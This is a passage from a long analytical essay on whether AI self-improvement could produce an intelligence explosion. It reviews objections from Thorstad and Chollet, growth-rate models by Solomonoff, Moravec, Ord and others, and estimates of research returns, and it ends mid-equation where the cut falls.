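He also warned about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and one-tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a strong objection to growth that keeps accelerating, but a much weaker one to the weak form of the explosion premise, in which progress jumps to a faster pace and stays there. Ord pointed out that a tenfold speedup would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year, and many of the dangers of an explosion, even if the shape of the curve never changed.

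Thorstad's remaining general argument is that growth through many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and requires extraordinary evidence. Physical limits make such growth less likely still. But the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Thorstad was criticizing a hypothesis of sustained, accelerating growth, and he observed that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to satisfy it. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, however, the same increase would take only twenty, which would be soon enough for Chalmers. One can therefore reject the steepest growth curves and still accept his conclusion, but someone would have to give a reason to expect ten successive doublings.

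Bostrom tried to give such reasons by listing ways in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, might stay low. Engineers could, for example, simplify the first working brain simulation, give a system far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad found these scenarios plausible but thought Bostrom had concluded too much from them, because each could produce some quick gains and then run out. He noted that humanity already has the whole Library of Congress, and that this knowledge has produced only limited gains. The comparison is slightly unfair, since a machine might read the whole library, which no person has done. But the machine would get the gains of a first reading only once, and the argument requires continuing gains.

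Bostrom also suggested that only one software insight might be missing, and that AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could quickly improve itself. Thorstad replied that both are possible, but that they merely restate the hope they were supposed to support.

Bostrom's most explosive model assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so each gain makes the next one easier. He based this on the history of computing, in which capacity had doubled about every 18 months with what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad objected that the effort had grown enormously, and that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence. The same model gives only exponential growth if recalcitrance stays constant while design effort grows in proportion to intelligence, and linear growth if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence.

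### Intelligence, environment and culture

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to the idea that an intelligence can be improved in isolation. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduced Chollet's own summary of his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argued that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and that the environment, not the brain, currently holds people back. If he is right, a better brain in the same surroundings would achieve much less than Good supposed.

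Chollet also made an empirical argument, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that no single person can design an intelligence greater than their own, since none of the billions who have lived has done so. This argument is weaker than it looks because almost none of those people tried, and for most of history nobody had a computer to try with. The argument for an explosion also does not require a lone inventor.

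But Chollet's point does reveal a flaw in the induction. Chalmers treated it as true by definition that the first AI+ system is more intelligent than its creator, which is safe only if the creator is one person. If a whole research community builds the system, the gap in Good's definition reappears. The obvious solution is Solomonoff's, which is to compare a community of machines with the human one.

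Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, but the real world does have patterns.

He illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. A simple rule estimates the chance of heads from the M heads and N tails seen so far:

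chance of heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. It can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always answers 73%. A person is more general still, because they would also notice if heads and tails alternated. None of them could help predict pure noise. But intelligence can be more or less general without being universal, which is all the argument requires.

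The objection from culture is harder to dismiss. Chollet pointed out that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence. Chalmers had already answered similar objections by saying that designers could give an AI a body and a culture, or simulate them. Yudkowsky responded with the example of the board game Go, where human skill depends on a culture of teachers and recorded games. AlphaGo started by learning from recorded human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero started without human games, played against itself for three days, and became far stronger than any human player.

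Go is an unusually favourable case, though. A program can play itself as often as the hardware allows, and the rules always decide who won. A new drug or a new theory of economics can't be tested as often or judged as clearly. Ord noted that much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. So the environment probably limits which abilities could explode and how quickly, but this is far from showing that an explosion is impossible.

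Chollet has since argued that intelligence itself has an upper limit. In a post quoted and disputed in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. If he is right, this counts against an explosion only if human brains are already near the limit. Chalmers thought it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come that close. Even if it had, machines could still be faster and more numerous than humans. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years, which would be far beyond us whether or not we called it more intelligent.

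### Explosion without a single mind

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas agree with Chollet that intelligence is social, but they conclude that an explosion is already under way (*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, *Science*, 2026). They reject only the idea of one giant mind raising itself to godlike intelligence, which they call almost certainly wrong.

In their view, earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of combining minds, without individual brains having to improve. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any one lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, so the system was, in a sense, more intelligent than he was. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves,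 divide up a task and combine the results.

Their main experimental evidence concerns reasoning models, AI systems that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Some of the same researchers had found that two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like an internal debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. When the researchers encouraged this style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Models rewarded only for correct answers also came to use it more.

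This is good evidence that argument helps a model to reason. It bears much less on the proportionality thesis, which applies to societies as well as to single minds. It remains open whether a better society of agents could design a still better one, and how much better that one would be. Yudkowsky had told Chollet that it makes little practical difference whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, if it pursues its goals coherently. He may have underrated how hard it is to get a hundred agents to cooperate. But Evans and colleagues don't show that a collective explosion would be slower or smaller than an individual one.

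Their statement that the explosion is "already here" should be read as carefully as Altman's and Clark's claims about the singularity. They mean a change in how minds combine, and in that sense the spread of writing was also an intelligence explosion, although it took thousands of years. They don't report any acceleration of AI progress, so they don't contradict Chan and colleagues, who thought an explosion of that kind had not yet happened.

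### Intelligence has no agreed scale

Evans and colleagues also say that intelligence has many dimensions and is not a single quantity that must be either above or below the human level. This is a problem for the proportionality thesis, because a "proportionate" increase has no meaning without a scale. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

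Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad cited research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and similarly modest gains in weather prediction and protein folding. He took this as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But Ord pointed out that the usual chess rating, Elo, is a logarithm of playing strength. An advantage of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Both descriptions are correct, and the chess results don't show which one is the real rate of progress.

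This weakens Thorstad's argument considerably, but it doesn't help his opponents much either. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad asked whether computers had therefore become 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who says that AI is improving exponentially has to say what they are measuring and explain why growth in that measure should bring equal growth in the ability to design machines.

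Ord showed that some conclusions survive a change of scale. If a quantity grows beyond every limit, so does its logarithm. Switching between the two can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but it can't turn unlimited growth into limited growth. Other changes of scale can do exactly that. Ord's example was reliability. Suppose that a system works on one-hour tasks and gets better at avoiding mistakes:

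| Tasks done correctly | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 99% | 100 hours |
| 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 99.99% | 10,000 hours |
| 100% | Infinite |

A graph of this progress as time between failures can reach infinity on a definite date, but a graph of the same progress as a success rate only reaches 100%. The system has then become fully reliable at one kind of task, which is useful but hardly superhuman. Ord called this a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 break down at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that the breakdown came from the coordinates rather than the black hole itself.

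Ord thought that a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR, behaves in a similar way. It measures the length of the computer tasks that an AI system can complete, judged by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, however long, but the system might still be bad at creative work or at learning from a few examples.

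Chalmers's own solution was to base the argument not on intelligence but on any ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and other abilities improve along with programming, those abilities will explode too.

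This version avoids the objection that intelligence isn't a single thing, but it also proves less. An explosion in programming ability need not bring one in wisdom, diplomacy or the ability to wage war, and each of those links needs its own argument. Chalmers expected enough of them to hold to make the explosion interesting, though he called the extent of the correlation an open question. The argument also still depends on the proportionality thesis, now applied to programming ability, which has no natural scale either.

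The date on which a system reaches a given level of ability doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered. A definition based on how soon advances arrive, like that of Chan and colleagues, therefore avoids part of the problem, but it still requires choosing which advances count and estimating how long they would have taken without AI.

### The version that survives

The argument does not justify Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case that several abilities would explode if nothing intervened, and he later said he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible. Thorstad concluded that nobody should yet place substantial confidence in an explosion, but he did not argue that one was physically impossible. Chalmers and Thorstad disagree less than their titles suggest, and much of their disagreement is about how strong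 a case believers have to make.

The premises show only that an intelligence explosion is possible under certain conditions. AI systems would have to become better at the whole job of designing AI than the community that built them. Their gains would then have to stay steady for dozens of generations, or at least shrink slowly enough, and each generation would have to be short. If any of these conditions fails, AI may still improve itself and become very powerful, but the argument no longer shows that it will far surpass human intelligence.

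The remaining condition is that nobody stops the process. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. De Garis's Terrans would be a defeater of this kind. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first.

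Measurements can change how likely the other conditions seem, but they may not settle the question in advance. Ord showed that returns observed over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about returns outside that period, because weak returns at one stage could be followed by much stronger ones, or the reverse. According to a summary of an interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thought recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, but that it was still credible that it would.

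## What kind of growth would a self-improvement loop produce?

Self-improvement could fade out, continue steadily or run away, depending on how the speed of progress changes as AI gets better. Most mathematical models of the loop put this into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A measures how good AI is, and is easiest to think of as efficiency, the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the current level of A affects that speed. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, whatever its level. Doubling A doubles the speed if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

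### The growth exponent

In the three cases below, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so every curve begins by rising at 10% a year.

| Years | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | No value |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | No value |

When p is below 1, A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls. At p = 1 the percentage rate never changes, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the percentage rate rises along with A, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date:

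t* = 1 / (k(p − 1)A₀^(p−1))

where A₀ is the starting level. For the last column this gives 1/(0.1 × 1 × 1), or 10 years.

The percentage growth rate is kA^(p−1), so each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^(p−1). With p = 2, the rate doubles each time, so each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the next 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, for a total of 10 years. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years, and with p = ½, each takes 41% longer than the last, so in both cases the total time grows without limit.

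Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He then found that any exponent p above 1 produces one, and that it comes later as p falls towards 1 but always at a finite date. With the same k and starting level as in the table, a curve with p = 1.01 reaches infinity after 1,000 years. After 50 years it has risen 169-fold and the exponential 148-fold, a gap that rough measurements could easily miss. So an exponent slightly above 1 makes little difference over the next few decades.

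The "doomsday" formula for world population is very close to the case p = 2. Sandberg described a model by the economist Michael Kremer that shows how such an exponent can arise. Kremer assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional both to the number of people and to the technology they already have, and that population rises to whatever number the technology can feed. Together, these assumptions create a feedback loop that gives population growth an exponent of 2.

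### When AI does the research

Recent models of AI research get their exponent in a similar way. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Ord wrote as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, δ is its basic productivity, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, λ is below 1 because extra researchers duplicate some of one another's work and are harder to coordinate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that a hundred times the research effort in one year speeds up research only about thirtyfold, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.74.

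The other letter, β (beta), measures how much harder ideas get to find as A rises. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep A growing exponentially forever. If β were 1, the same researchers would add only a fixed amount to A each year, so its percentage growth rate would fall. For any β above 0, exponential progress needs a growing research workforce. Jones suggested that an exponentially growing population had supplied that workforce.

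Once AI systems do all the research, the workforce no longer depends on how many people there are. Suppose that a laboratory devotes computing power C to running AI researchers, and A is the efficiency with which they use it. Then L = CA, because doubling the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the first equation again, with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β.

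The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Dividing both sides by β turns this into the condition that r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The ratio has a simple meaning, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains in terms of doublings. If research effort doubles, r is the number of times that efficiency doubles as a result. One doubling of efficiency is enough to double the workforce again, so when r is above 1, each round more than pays for the next. (Readers of the original papers should know that Ord writes r for the exponent p, while Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio.)

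The next table keeps λ at 0.8 and varies β, with a first doubling that takes one year.

| β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20.2 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 4.7 years | 5.3 years |

In the first row, the percentage growth rate falls over time, yet the loop still produces a thousandfold gain in about twenty years. The speed depends on β as well as r, because p − 1 = β(r − 1). With λ = 0.16 and β = 0.1, r is again 1.6, but p is only 1.06, and the model reaches infinity in almost 25 years instead of five.

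*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same threshold, and credits the researcher Tom Davidson with the term "software-only singularity" for runaway growth on a fixed stock of computing power. It also calls the model highly simplistic. The model assumes, for example, that efficiency turns into research labour without loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) drops that assumption by splitting the loop into three links. A 1% gain in efficiency raises AI capabilities by some percentage, a 1% gain in capabilities raises research effort by some percentage, and research effort improves efficiency with returns r. The loop accelerates only if the product of the three is above 1. If the first two percentages are 0.8% and 0.7%, the product is 0.56r, so r has to exceed about 1.8.

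The treatment of cleverer researchers is harder to defend than the treatment of more numerous ones. Chan and colleagues also considered gains in training efficiency, which let a laboratory train a more capable system on the same computers. To get the same equation, they had to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they called potentially questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the two kinds of progress separately. In its model, efficiency gains act like population growth for AI labour, while capability gains raise the limit on what researchers can do without adding more of them, and a fixed population of AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth. This may undervalue capability because, as Chan and colleagues pointed out, even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

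### Solomonoff's and Moravec's hardware loops

Solomonoff had already made research labour depend on its own output in 1985, with cheaper computers in the place of more efficient software. Solomonoff used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The first equation describes money buying scientists, and the second describes scientists making computing cheaper. Solomonoff set a at 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give:

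dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, and the community grows with an exponent of 2. Solomonoff calculated that it would reach infinity after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback. He thought that all of this depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, which had required one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

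Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, added the handover from people to machines. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of the power of computer chips. If computers also add knowledge in proportion to their speed, then in suitable units

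dV/dt = V + V²

The first term is the human contribution and the second is the computers'. While V is small, the human term dominates and growth is almost exactly exponential. Later the squared term takes over, and V goes to infinity.

Moravec suspected that his assumption about knowledge was too optimistic, since new discoveries often make older ones obsolete rather than adding to them. He tried weaker assumptions and found the singularity hard to remove. Making computer speed merely proportional to knowledge gave exponential growth, with no singularity. But there was a singularity again when he also let the number of computers grow with knowledge, so that total computing power rose as the square of knowledge.

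### How predictable is the date?

In Moravec's model, the handover from people to computers happens late. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before speed becomes infinite in the model, the computers' contribution has made them less than 1% faster than people alone would have. Three years before, they are about 55% faster, and three and a half months before, they are roughly ten times as fast. Long records of steady progress would therefore look nearly the same whether or not such a singularity was coming.

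The predicted date also depends on how "doubling time" is defined. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, used Chan and colleagues' illustrative values, which give a p of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The model reaches infinity after 16.65 months if 4.5 months is how long a doubling would take at today's growth rate, but after 19 months if it is how long the first doubling actually takes as growth speeds up.

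Li and colleagues then replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as A rises. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the single date becomes a spread of possible dates. Even for a forecaster who knew every parameter, the uncertainty would stay the same in proportion to the time remaining. Not knowing the exponent p makes the date much more uncertain. If p might be barely above 1, the average wait for A to reach infinity is infinite, even when A is certain to get there, because the smallest exponents delay it so long.

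Li and colleagues also asked how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady growth. Their ideal observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows exactly what pattern to look for. With p at 1.39 and improvements of 1% each, their formula implies that this observer needs about 130 improvements to keep the risk of error to 5%, and by then A is 3.6 times its starting level. With improvements of 10% each, the observer needs only about 29, but by then A has risen sixteenfold. Real observers, who see product releases and unverified results, would presumably take longer. Li and colleagues presented these results as properties of the model, not forecasts of AI.

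### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In all the models so far, growth that stays faster than exponential ends in infinity. Ord showed that this comes from the choice of formula. If f(A) is the speed of progress at level A, the time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

There is a singularity if and only if the total is finite. Faster-than-exponential growth is an easier condition to meet, because it only requires f(A) to rise faster than in proportion to A.

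The equation dA/dt = A log A meets the second condition but not the first. The percentage growth rate is log A, so each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas with p above 1 each doubling multiplies it. Successive doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times grows slowly but without limit, unlike the sum of the series 5, 2.5, 1.25, so A is finite on every date.

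This kind of growth is doubly exponential. Starting from A = 2, the curve reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three, and about 3 × 10¹⁶ after four.

Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He argued that each user of a network gains in proportion to the logarithm of its size, so n users gain n log n in total. Ord gave a similar example in which every AI researcher benefits slightly from the work of all the others. But this form only narrowly avoids a singularity, since Ord and Moravec both found that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back. Ord added that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this narrow range, and he would have treated it as little more than a curiosity if he had considered only continuous equations.

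His result does show that a rising growth rate need not lead to a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many people would conclude that it was heading for one. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never becomes infinite.

### The time a loop takes

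A differential equation assumes that every improvement starts producing further improvements immediately, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl builds up in steps. The steps are much longer in AI research, where designing a better way to train a model takes months and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Ord called the time for one trip round the loop the "generation time".

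If every loop takes the same time, A can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gains, because only a finite number of loops fit in before that date and each adds a finite amount. Take p = 2 with k = 1 and A starting at 1, and measure time in years. The continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each loop instead takes a year and adds A² to A at the end, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 and then about 10 trillion after six years. This too is doubly exponential growth. Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity was a narrow exception among continuous equations, but with loops of fixed length it is the ordinary result whenever f(A) rises faster than in proportion to A.

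Doubling times are misleading here. In the fifth year of that sequence, A doubles almost 11 times, or once every 34 days on average, and the average doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. But each pass through the loop still takes a year, so there is no singularity. Ord therefore wanted AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

The argument also holds for a laboratory that improves many things at once, on overlapping schedules, even if some of those loops are short, as long as every loop has some minimum length. Over any period shorter than that minimum, the feedback comes only from systems that already existed when the period began, so A can't become infinite within it. Li and colleagues reached the same result with a continuous equation in which improvements take effect after a fixed delay. When r is above 1, the number of times A has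 doubled is eventually multiplied by r in every delay period. With r = 1.5 and a delay of six months, that number grows almost 58-fold in five years, but A remains finite.

### Ord's theorem

Infinity becomes possible again if the loops get shorter. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive loops take. Ord proved that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

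- The loop times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many loops fit in before some date.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that A passes every level if the loop runs often enough.

Both conditions are necessary, because without the first, only finitely many improvements happen before any given date, and without the second, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many improvements. Together they are also sufficient, since infinitely many loops finish before a certain date and carry A past every finite level. Ord named the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who described a runner repeatedly covering half the remaining distance.

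Infinitely many loops can finish in a finite time only if the loop times shrink fast enough. If the nth loop takes 1/2ⁿ years, all the loops together take one year. If it takes 1/n years, the loop times still shrink towards zero, but the first thousand loops take about 7.5 years, the first million take about 14.4, and the total grows without limit.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, each loop multiplies A by 2^A, but the loop times shrink only as 1/n, so there is no singularity. In another, the nth loop adds only 1/n to A, but the loop times shrink as 1/n^1.01, and A reaches infinity after about 101 units of time. Ord concluded that a singularity depends mainly on shortening the loop, and that the size of each gain hardly matters.

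The second example also shows that a mathematical singularity may mean little in practice. Halfway to the date when A becomes infinite, the process has completed about 10³⁰ loops, and A has risen by only about 70. The first process, which never reaches infinity, passed that level almost immediately.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Ord illustrated shortening loops with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose that AIs do all the work of making computers faster. Each time they double computing speed, they also double their own speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, at which point computing speed is infinite. Both conditions of the theorem hold, since the times have a finite total and every loop doubles A.

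The researchers need not speed up quite that quickly to produce a singularity. Ord credited Moravec with working out how much speedup is enough. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, there is no singularity. If it is n² times as fast, there is a singularity, which arrives after about 3.3 years if the first loop takes 2 years.

Now suppose that no loop can take less than three months, because factories and experiments need at least that long.

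| Years | No minimum loop time | Three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinity | 32 |
| 5 | No value | 512 |
| 6 | No value | 8,192 |

The two columns agree until three months before the singularity. If the floor were lower, someone could watch the first fifteen doublings and still have no warning of it. With the floor, growth eventually becomes exponential, at sixteenfold a year. By the sixth year computers are 8,192 times as fast as at the start, compared with eight times if speed had doubled every two years. If each loop added a fixed amount to A instead of doubling it, the floor would make growth linear.

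The minimum time needed for each round of improvement therefore matters a lot. Changes to a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, can take seconds to design. Ord expected gains from such quick loops to run out soon if the model itself stayed the same, because they affect only a tiny part of what makes AI good at research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treated the months needed to train each new system as a major obstacle, but thought that better algorithms could progressively shorten training. Shorter training could keep progress accelerating for a while, but it would satisfy the Zeno condition only if training times could keep shrinking towards zero, which Ord thought highly unlikely.

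### Four phases of an explosion

Ord combined the floor on loop times with a ceiling on A, and suggested that an intelligence explosion might pass through four phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly the same pace as before. Then AI takes over more of the work, the loops get shorter, and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the loops can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher machine speed. Finally, A approaches its ceiling and levels off.

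A model with a singularity could still fit the second phase well, and would fail only as the loops approached their minimum length. Chan and colleagues accepted that their own equation can't hold to infinity, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

Economic history may contain a precedent. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarised, studied estimates of world output over two million years. He found that a few periods of exponential growth fitted them better than a single curve rising to infinity. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, with fairly abrupt changes between eras. The estimates for the distant past are rough, but they show that a long acceleration can consist of separate exponentials and need not lead to a singularity.

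The phases in Ord's picture depend on having enough room below the ceiling. If AI could become only a hundred times more efficient, A might level off before machine-speed growth had properly begun. With more room, the third phase could produce far more growth than everything before it. Suppose efficiency doubles every year under human researchers and every month once AI has taken over. Eighteen months at machine speed would then multiply efficiency by 262,144, a gain that would take human researchers 18 years, yet the curve would never come near a singularity.

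## What could stop or slow the loop?

Millions of automated researchers would not by themselves make AI progress explode. They would still have to keep finding new ideas, test them on a limited number of computers, do every part of the job, and wait for training to finish. Chan and colleagues thought an intelligence explosion could overcome these obstacles, but they called the evidence mixed and sometimes indirect. The obstacles can also add up, so two together may stop a loop that could withstand one.

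### Diminishing returns

A software intelligence explosion requires the returns to research effort, r, to stay above 1, meaning that each doubling of effort brings more than one doubling of efficiency. Chan and colleagues took their values for r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. The article covers computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

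Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort in each field from the number of papers published each year. They compared the growth in effort with existing estimates of how fast software had improved, measured by the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Their statistical method gives a central value and a range of plausible ones.

The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% intervals were 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. The first two intervals extend below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with a loop that fades out. Only the interval for language models, which matter most for today's AI, lies entirely above 1, and its lower bound is just slightly above it.

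Chan and colleagues worked out what such values would mean once AI did all the research. Averaging the central estimates across the three fields gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, an estimate of the current pace. A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to 9:

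4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The following table continues the same series.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 5th | 46 days | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 9th | 16 days | 17.3 | 11 times |
| 15th | 3 days | 18.7 | 58 times |
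| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 | 223 times |
| 30th | 78 minutes | 19.0 | 3,300 times |

The model in the previous section reaches infinity at 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling, so it must fail before then. Training a leading system can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling takes only 16 days. One new system could bring several doublings at once, so the tenfold speed-up is still possible, but doublings every few hours are hard to believe.

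The value of λ is also suspicious. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although extra researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill called such values unrealistic but hoped that the ratio of λ to β was still about right. However, the timing also depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same r and a λ of 0.74, the conservative figure from the previous section, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

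Chan and colleagues named several ways the estimates of r could be wrong. The most likely source of overestimation is that computing power grew rapidly in the same years as research effort. Some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may therefore have been made possible by bigger computers, and r would be lower if the stock of computers stopped growing.

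Other biases would make the true r higher. Most estimates leave out better software for using tools and improvements made after a model's initial training. They may also underestimate the benefit of having cleverer researchers rather than more of them. Counting papers could distort the result in either direction, because ideas cross between fields. Language models, for example, use "residual connections", which owe a great deal to work in computer vision. The existing estimates of r also measure training efficiency, so it is unclear whether the returns would be the same for inference efficiency, meaning how little computation a trained model needs to run.

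Even a perfect estimate would come from conditions very different from those of an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill pointed out that economists developed the underlying equation for economies in which research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion they would grow by orders of magnitude.

Some direct evidence about the returns to AI labour comes from a METR test described in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. They seem to have made the easy improvements and then got stuck. This is a single task, and better agents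 might get further, but it shows that buying more AI labour is not yet equivalent to hiring more good researchers.

### Computing power for experiments

Most ideas in AI research need testing, and the tests use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers rises sharply while the number of computers stays the same.

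One simple way to describe the problem is to write research effort as

R = K^ε L^(1−ε)

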